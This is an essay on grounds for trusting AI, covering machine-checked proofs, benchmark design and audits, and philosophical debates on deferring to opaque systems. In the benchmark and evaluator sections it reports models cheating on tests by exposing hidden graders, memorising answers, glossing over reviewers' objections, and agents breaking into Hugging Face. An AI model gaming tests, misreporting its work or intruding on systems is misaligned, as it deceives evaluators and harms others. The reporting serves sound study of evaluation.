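Two papers are a very small sample. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar failures, although this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models may do better. Comparing these results with OpenAI's mathematics also doesn't isolate the effect of a checker, because the models and the kinds of problem both differed. But the agents' records suggest why a checker helps. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, however many caveats the author adds, whereas the agents could treat a reviewer's fundamental objection as one more caveat to mention in the text.

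### Certified but not understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

The next day, two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations used several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if every checker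 had an unnoticed bug. The proof could also be useless if the formal statement were wrong, but that statement is short enough for experts to read. The referees of the Kepler proof had spent years on it without becoming this certain.

The new proof also settles OpenAI's quasi-Riemann claim, because if the zeros in question all have real part 1/2, none has real part above 7/8. It doesn't show that the argument in OpenAI's manuscripts is valid, so someone still has to read them.

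Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", so even the human author does not claim to understand it all. But anyone who repeats every step of a valid proof learns that the theorem is true, which makes the proof different from an opaque neural network.

For some purposes that is enough. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was guaranteed to work only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge says his method proves that form too. If it does, a programmer can rely on Miller's test without reading the proof, as doctors could rely on streptomycin before anyone knew how it killed bacteria. On this view, a proof only has to establish that a theorem is true, and understanding it as well is an extra requirement.

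Many mathematicians think the main point of a proof is to show why a theorem is true. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth, and that people wanted to understand why it was true. James Maynard made a similar distinction about the new Riemann proof, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*. He said that establishing a theorem is different from explaining it, and that mathematicians now have to find the essential ideas inside an enormous formalisation. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics.

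In October, the Association for Human Mathematics called OpenAI's release a display of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the association urged a return to science centred on human understanding, and that Tao shared its statement. OpenAI's advisory group was milder, saying that publication only starts a process and that people need time to fit the results into what they already know, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

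After a kernel accepts a proof, specialists still have to decide whether the result is new and whether it matters, and turn millions of lines into an argument that a person can learn. They can fail at this even with shorter texts. Infobae's November article mentions a mathematician who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But experts unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof within weeks, and in the letter quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expects his own argument to become much simpler.

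Understanding why a theorem holds also has a practical use, because it often lets a mathematician see which changes to the statement would break it. A certificate covers only one exact statement, so it is little help to someone who needs a slightly different one. This argument will weaken if AI systems can prove each variation on request. Mathematicians who want to know why the primes behave as they do would still have a reason to read the proof, but they might find it harder to get funding for this work.

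## Benchmarks and audits as grounds for trusting AI

Most people who rely on an AI system can't follow its calculations and have nothing like Lean's kernel to check its answers. AI companies and outside testers instead offer them scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and audit reports from inspectors who have looked inside the company.

A benchmark has a set of tasks, a rule for deciding whether a model has done each one, and a way of combining the results into one number. A model that passes 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%. A buyer can use such scores to compare two systems without understanding either. But somebody has to choose the tasks, write the rule and set the test conditions, and in 2026 these choices greatly affected some prominent scores.

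### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

The Californian nonprofit METR (2026) tried in June to measure how long a task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve of this kind to the results:

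chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's "time horizon", the value of *t* at which its chance of success is 50%. If *h* were 11 hours and *β* were 1, the model would complete about 92% of one-hour tasks and a third of 22-hour tasks. The horizon refers to human working time, not how long the model can run, as eWeek points out in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

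Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
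| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting the tasks Sol cheated on as failures may understate its ability, because it might have been able to do some of them honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do, and discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks, which matter most to the estimate.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still had to say whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, citing OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. METR relied on its experts' judgment because it could not answer the question from the benchmark.

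### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test with two harnesses. With the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the test, gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

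| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The two scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the harness clearly made most of the difference. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than its best result with the standard harness.

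OpenAI had complained about the standard conditions five weeks before Astra's launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. Customers can use these features, so the higher score may be a better guide to what they will get. ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models under identical, minimal conditions, and the lower score is more useful for that purpose. Like the choice of discount rate for a dam, the choice of harness depends on what the number is for. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

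The labels are easily lost when scores are reported. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work, and does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general.

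### Correct repairs that failed

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software, using 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of each problem and the project's code, then writes a change that must pass tests the model can't see. Three experts reviewed each problem before it went into the benchmark. Companies routinely reported their models' scores.

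OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

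OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were flawed. A model that solved only the other 418 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Models could also pass flawed problems by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every model OpenAI checked could recall the original fixes or specific details of some problems.

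OpenAI stopped reporting scores on an earlier benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An AI-assisted review put the figure at 27.4%, and human reviewers put it at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and others were so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others.

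OpenAI was competing on the benchmarks it audited. The Decoder noted that OpenAI might gain from retiring SWE-bench Verified, since leaked answers can make rivals look better. But OpenAI published examples that others can check, and its own model was among those that had learned the answers. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had found models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

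### When a score becomes a target

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording in a 1997 article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A benchmark score is useful at first because a model that repairs software well will usually pass the tests. Once sales and reputations depend on the score, a company has a reason to do anything that raises it, and some methods cost less than building a better model. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of new problems, but one was trained on the answers to a quarter of the benchmark. If it gets all of those right, it will score 25% + 0.75 × 60%, or 70%. The extra ten points don't mean it will handle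 a buyer's own software any better. A company can cause this by accident when it trains on public web pages that contain the answers, whereas a psychologist who tried several analyses to get below the 5% threshold knew she had tried them.

The same difficulty affects measures of safety. METR found it partly reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught those models to avoid detection. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by not penalising models during training for what they write in their reasoning.

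Testers can keep the problems secret. ARC Prize takes its main scores from games it doesn't publish, although a company's servers must receive the games when its model plays them. Secrecy makes answers harder to learn in advance, but it also stops outsiders from finding bad questions. OpenAI's engineers could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its problems and tests.

Human graders can help with scoring. OpenAI recommends its own benchmark GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. A reviewer can accept a good repair that uses an unexpected name and reject a cheat that passes every test. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other, as MYCIN's judges did. They are also independent only if they don't work for the company whose model they are grading.

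### What an audit checks

Benchmarks measure a model, but they reveal little about whether a company monitors its models or would admit to an accident. Audits are supposed to cover this. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, warned about their limits in his influential book *The Audit Society* (1997), after audits had spread in Britain in the 1980s and early 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they mainly check its own system for controlling its work, and the organisation then produces records that are easy to check.

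An inspector might confirm that every teacher in a school has written lesson plans without checking whether the children are learning. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure the public whether or not the work is good. When an audited organisation fails, people tend to demand stricter audits and seldom ask what an audit can achieve.

Power's argument is a good reason to ask whether inspectors of AI companies will try to defeat the safeguards or only read about them. Record-keeping is still useful, because a company that has to log its accidents may learn from them.

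In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*) and, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring an audit "of compliance" with its section on these frameworks. This comes close to what Power feared, because a developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it and get a good report.

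The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. This creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing, where a client can replace an auditor who is too strict. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

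### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and work with an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A board committee at each company will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

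Three of these four commitments are to check or oversee the controls in the first, and each company decides what those controls are meant to do. An outside evaluator could try to get past them, but the accord doesn't require this. It sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company finds its own inspector, and that commitment doesn't specify who pays. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump calls it morally binding. A company could therefore break its commitment by ignoring its auditor without breaking the law.

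### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators are a better answer to Power's argument. They work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training and question the people who build it. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. CNA reports in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies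 on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR if it offends an AI company.

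On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information from it for technical, security or commercial reasons. Mother Jones may be biased, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but others agree about the limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

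An embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem can report it, but the company still decides what to do, and redactions can leave readers unable to judge the report. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had removed much of the supporting detail because it was commercially sensitive and might help others speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. OpenAI had more control over METR's June report on Sol, because it had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR said OpenAI had not changed the report's conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

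Readers of such reports therefore have to decide whether to trust the evaluators. Some politicians and businesses may be reluctant to, because critics have attacked several evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes the dispute. Readers can't tell from evaluators' expertise and access whether they are trustworthy, just as strangers couldn't judge Boyle's honesty from his skill with an air pump.

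Evaluators also have more material than they can read. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

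## Does deferring to AI continue the shift or depart from it?

Since the nineteenth century, people have handed work over to cameras, forms and formulas, much as the Hugging Face investigators handed theirs to AI agents. Some scholars see AI as another of these methods, while others think relying on it is a new kind of trust. The table below compares the nine cases on transparency, consistency, accountability and validation.

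| Method | Can an outsider follow the steps? | Does the same case get the same answer? | Who answers for an error? | Can anyone check the results against outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic atlas | Yes, except for the choice of specimen | The picture is fixed, but readers may differ | The atlas maker, through his reputation | Yes, by surgery or autopsy |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Yes, with expert help | Only with the same discount rate | The agency | Forecasts yes, the discount rate no |
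| Significance test | Yes, if the authors publish their data and choices | Only if analysts make the same choices | The authors, rarely | Yes, by repeating the study |
| Randomised trial | Yes | Usually, apart from chance | The investigators and the drug company | The trial is itself such a check |
| Prediction formula | Yes if published, no if secret | Yes | The official who uses it, in part | Yes, if the records are sound |
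| Expert system | Yes, rule by rule | Yes | The doctor or firm that uses it | XCON yes, MYCIN mostly against other experts |
| AI that reads mammograms | No | Yes for one version of the software, no for radiologists | The radiologist, sometimes the maker | Yes, after about two years |
| AI-written proof in Lean | Each step, but often not the idea | Yes | Whoever publishes it | The kernel checks it instead |
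| Benchmark or audit of AI | In part, since some tasks and evidence are secret | Only with the same scoring rules | The tester and the company, weakly | Seldom |

For every method in the table, someone who made it or chose to use it is accountable for its errors, and how much they risk depends more on laws and employers than on the method. Consistency also depends on people, because two officials get the same answer only after someone has settled which discount rate, analysis or harness to use.

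Deferring to AI departs from the earlier shift most clearly in transparency. A court could order Northpointe to explain COMPAS, but a company that handed over its mammography network would give the court a long list of weights and no reasons. There is no such break in validation. The Army engineers could defend a dam with steps that anyone could follow, but they had no way to test whether the cost-benefit ratio was right. A hospital can count the cancers its software missed, even though it can't show the steps the software took. Whether AI continues the shift therefore depends largely on whether people trusted procedures for their steps or for their results.

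### Opacity before neural networks

Long before hospitals used neural networks, scientists relied on calculations that nobody could follow. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) dates this reliance to the mid-1940s, when researchers first ran simulations on electronic computers. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every step that bears on whether the result is justified, and essentially opaque if no human being could know every such step.

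Some simulations give each of many simulated individuals a few rules, and the crowd forms patterns that nobody could have found without running the program. Humphreys concluded that computers had become better authorities than people in a growing number of sciences. People then have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

Opacity is therefore older than machine learning, but simulations and neural networks are opaque in different ways. A scientist who simulates an epidemic has written down how she thinks the disease spreads, even if she can't follow the billions of calculations that follow from it. Critics can challenge those assumptions, as the railways challenged the Corps's interest rate. Nobody wrote down which features a mammography network uses to detect cancer, so critics can challenge only its design, its data and its results.

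### The argument that AI continues the shift

The case for continuity has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Procedures won trust by taking decisions away from individuals whose discretion outsiders distrusted, and by building up a good record.
2. An AI system can do both.
3. People therefore have the same reasons to trust AI as they had to trust procedures.

AI attracts many people for the same reasons that earlier mechanical procedures did. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, report that scientists hope AI will make research more productive and more objective by overcoming human shortcomings. Charles Babbage recommended machines for similar reasons. Tarleton Gillespie, a digital media scholar quoted in The Hedgehog Review (2014), contrasts an editor's choices, which are backed by training and certification, with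 the "proceduralized choices of a machine".

Philosophers have worked out the part about records in most detail. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from Alvin Goldman's theory that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman's example was an espresso machine. One good cup may be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too, whether or not the drinker knows how the machine works.

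Durán and Formanek apply Goldman's reliabilism to computer simulations. Under their account, computational reliabilism, a researcher may believe a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They add a condition that Goldman left out: anyone who calls a method reliable must have reasons for saying so. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated can be no more reliable than the random-number generator that sets the starting positions, so somebody has to check the generator too. They admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

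They list four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with observations.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked before, or failed, show researchers what to expect.
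- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists approve the assumptions and know roughly what results to expect. This is usually weak evidence, but it counts for more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One followed individual people, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel and assumed that people within each region mixed evenly. Both predicted nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak, although the second predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would be infected. Researchers could put more trust in the timing because such different models had produced similar results for it.

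Durán has since extended the account from simulations to algorithms more broadly. He and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) that reliability gives doctors a reason to trust medical AI and that doctors do not always need more transparency.

Only some of the four sources work well for a neural network. Engineers can verify that the software calculates correctly, but they have no equations that specify what the network should have learned. Two networks that agree may have learned the same mistake from the same labels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two epidemic models built on different principles. Specialists also have fewer stated assumptions to examine. The case for relying on a neural network therefore rests mostly on validation and the system's track record.

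### Drugs that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London thinks validation can justify relying on AI in medicine without knowing how it works, because doctors already rely on validated treatments that no one fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and scientists are still unsure why it helps.

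Treatments with plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other operations for breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. London adds that a doctor's own judgment about an unusual patient is often as hard for others to inspect as a network's. He calls a general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice".

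*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret, even if it is less accurate. This preference matters because a system can't help patients if doctors don't use it. But doctors didn't adopt MYCIN even though it could show its rules, so making a system interpretable may not be enough to get them to use it.

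London would let hospitals use a network only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, just as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. He discusses a network, examined by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. They did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered these patients.

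Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London replies that the network had correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that a hospital should test a system on the decision it means to make. That is sound advice in general, but here the most direct test would mean withholding intensive care from some asthmatic patients to see how many died. Reading the model was a safer way to find the problem. London also suggests that fuller records of treatment would have corrected the ratings, but if nearly every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the records would include very few who did not.

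### Discretion moves, and records run out

AI removes discretion from only some people. A radiologist can't adjust the score her software gives, but its developers decided what it should learn. An objective function is the formula that a model is trained to maximize or minimize. It can specify how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to call back a healthy woman. The anthropologist Emanuel Moss spent nearly two years doing fieldwork among machine learning researchers. In his thesis, *The Objective Function* (2021), he reports that a senior researcher told colleagues at a laboratory meeting in New York in 2018 that "your objective function is subjective", meaning that they could choose whatever goal they liked.

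Andrews (2024), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, criticises the related belief that machine learning lets scientists draw conclusions from data without theory. She argues from two case studies that this belief makes research based on machine learning less trustworthy. Deferring to AI is not a complete break with the past, because the officials who draft tax codes also have discretion. But they have to write down their decisions, and taxpayers can read them.

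People who use chatbots have discretion too, since they choose how to word a question and whether to ask it again. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, cites research in which language models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options were reordered. A user who rephrases a question until she likes the answer is doing much the same thing as a psychologist who tries different analyses until one gives a significant result.

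Companies also frequently replace their AI models, and results from an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. Streptomycin, by contrast, was the same molecule in every patient, even though the bacteria changed.

People can build up a track record for an AI system only if they can check its answers. Doctors can count interval cancers, the ones that appear between screenings, but archaeologists can't go back to see where prehistoric people camped, and no later event will reveal the right discount rate. This problem may grow as AI improves, because people have most to gain from deferring on questions they can't answer themselves. They can't check those answers unless the system supplies a formal proof or later events confirm them. They can only guess that a system that does well on the questions they can check will also do well on the rest.

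The argument for continuity is therefore strongest for a fixed system with a narrow task and clear outcomes, such as the software in the MASAI trial. It is much weaker for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject and changes every few months.

### The argument that AI departs from it

The opposing argument starts from what people could do when they doubted a result:

1. If it came from a procedure, they could follow the steps and contest any of them.
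2. If it came from an expert, they could question him and see him punished for a serious error.
3. If it comes from an opaque AI system, they can do neither.
4. Trusting AI is therefore unlike trusting a procedure or a person.

Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, makes a version of this argument about researchers. Scientists constantly use results they can't check, and philosophers usually explain this by their trust in colleagues who take responsibility for their work and their tools. Koskinen thinks this explanation fails when the tools are opaque AI systems. Peters (2024) disagrees in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*. A scientist can take some responsibility for a tool she doesn't fully understand by testing it, reporting its failures and withdrawing a paper that relied on it.

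Most people never checked the procedures they relied on. Few shareholders can read company accounts, and few citizens ever checked the benefits claimed for a dam. But the railways did check, and everyone else gained from the arguments that followed. Taxpayers likewise benefit when other people's accountants examine the tax code closely. Nobody can check an opaque network on the public's behalf, and that is a bigger change than individuals losing a right to check that most of them never used.

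Experts' reasons were also less reliable than the argument implies. Goldberg's clinicians applied their own ideas inconsistently, and McDermott's specialists left out much of what they knew. London points out that people can usually invent several plausible reasons for a decision after making it. A chatbot can do this too, and its explanation may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

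A stated reason is useful even if it isn't the real one. A judge who says he jailed a man because the man had three earlier convictions has given an appeal court a reason it can reject. He will also have to explain himself if he releases the next man with the same record. A chatbot's explanation doesn't commit anyone to treating the next case the same way.

Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs people use to notice that a human expert is going wrong, such as hesitation or a breach of professional standards. This is too sweeping, because chatbots often express doubt and some programs attach a probability to each answer. Testers can compare those probabilities with how often the answers are right, but a patient can notice a doctor's hesitation without any such testing.

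Courts can make the company that sold a neural network pay for harm it causes, even though nobody can punish the network itself. Moss argues that machine learning may weaken individual judges, doctors and loan officers while preserving the power of courts, hospitals and banks. If he is right, people will still know whom to sue. But he also found that people in the field tend to turn criticism into more technical work and that they resist outside accountability.

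A company can pay damages and explain why it tested and sold its software, but it can't explain why the software gave one woman's mammogram a score of 4. Deferring to AI is therefore a real departure, but a smaller one than the argument claims, because people lose only the reason for a particular decision. A patient may not mind that loss if the treatment works, but a defendant may mind a great deal, because giving reasons is much of the purpose of a court hearing.

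### Trained judgment without a trained person

Both arguments compare AI with a written procedure, but a neural network is more like the brain-wave readers that Frederic and Erna Gibbs hoped to train, because it also learns from examples and can't explain its answers. One can therefore describe AI as a form of trained judgment, even though no trained person is doing the judging.

In *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016), the sociologist Angèle Christin argues that Daston and Galison's three ideals all help make sense of claims about the objectivity of algorithms and experts. Current claims illustrate each ideal. A company that says its software has uncovered the true pattern behind crime is claiming something like truth-to-nature. If it says that its software has no prejudices, it is appealing to mechanical objectivity. Radiologists who insist that an experienced reader must interpret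 the software's marks are relying on trained judgment.

One institution can follow two of these ideals at once. Stanford News (2017) reports Christin's finding that many judges and prosecutors do not use the risk scores their courts have adopted. Supporters had introduced the scores partly in response to racial bias in criminal justice. Such a court has officially adopted mechanical objectivity, but its judges still trust their own experience. In *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, Christin (2020) recommends studying how software, people and institutions change when they interact, which outsiders can do even if they can't understand the software.

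The absence of a person matters most when something unexpected happens. A radiologist who sees something strange can stop and call a colleague, but a neural network will score almost any image of the right size, even one that isn't a mammogram, unless its developers have added a check.

Professions also examined their members and could expel them. A hospital could assume that a radiologist who had passed her examinations would be able to read a slightly blurred image, because other people with her training could. The same score is weaker evidence about a network, whose answer can sometimes change because of small differences in an image that no radiologist would consider important.

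Image-reading software is better described as trained judgment than as a procedure or a new kind of authority. A hospital could therefore test it as it would test a new reader of images. The description is less useful for a proof in Lean, because Lean can check the proof without anyone having to rely on the judgment that produced it.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Lange compares two views of what a doctor who trusts an AI system should do with her own opinion. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, if the system is reliably better than she is, its verdict should replace her own reasons. On a total evidence view, she should weigh its verdict as one strong reason among others.

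Those who would replace the doctor's judgment with an AI system's point to the system's record, as Grove and Meehl pointed to the record of formulas when they argued against overruling them. But as with formulas, the doctor will do better than the system if she can recognise the cases where it has missed something.

Weighing the two opinions can also change what she does when it doesn't change her diagnosis. Suppose half her patients have a disease. The system is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, both for sick patients and for healthy ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the system says a patient is sick and she disagrees, then:

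chance that the patient is sick = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

She should still think that the patient is probably sick, but 69% is well below 90% and might justify another test. If she had replaced her opinion with the system's, she would have stopped at 90%. The calculation doesn't hold when she and the system have judged the same image, because they may make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

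Lange has three objections to replacement. Users may wrongly assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. People who get most of their information through AI may not notice that it has become distorted. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an opaque verdict gets no other reasoning in return.

He proposes that people should defer to a reliable system unless one of these conditions holds:

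- The question lies outside the area for which the system has passed tests.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks this would keep experts in practice and give them a reason to supervise AI that doesn't depend on moral or political values. It would also explain when distrust of AI is reasonable. He expects few current systems to meet his standard of reliability, although some narrow programs for medical imaging come close.

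His rule is closer to replacement than his description suggests, because the user defers in ordinary cases, where none of the conditions holds. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to fear that a doctor who only looks out for exceptions may not get enough practice to keep her skill.

The condition about overlooked reasons is also hard to apply to an opaque system. A doctor could look up whether MYCIN had a rule about a patient's recent burn, but she can't easily find out whether a network has picked up traces of an old injury in a scan. She can be confident that the system overlooked a fact only if the fact never reached it, such as something the patient has just told her.

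### A published score and an opaque network

Suppose a state wants help deciding which defendants to release before trial. Its prosecutors have published a score that adds up points for seven facts about a defendant. A company offers an opaque neural network that uses the defendant's whole file. In a test on the same 1,000 past cases, each was right 700 times about whether the defendant would return to court. The public trusts neither the prosecutors nor the company.

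If AI continues the shift from expert judgment to trusted procedures, a published scoring formula and a neural network with equally good track records should be equally acceptable. But a suspicious public also needs a reason to believe those track records. Any newspaper with the court files can use the formula to calculate every defendant's score and count the errors. To test the network, the newspaper needs the company's cooperation and assurance that the courts will use the version it tested. An independent evaluator could arrange both, but then the public would have to trust the evaluator.

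Someone who thinks AI departs from the shift would choose the published score, because a defendant could show that a clerk had counted one conviction twice, and his lawyer could argue that a court date missed ten years ago should not count. The public might still distrust the prosecutors who chose the seven facts, but it could challenge their choice.

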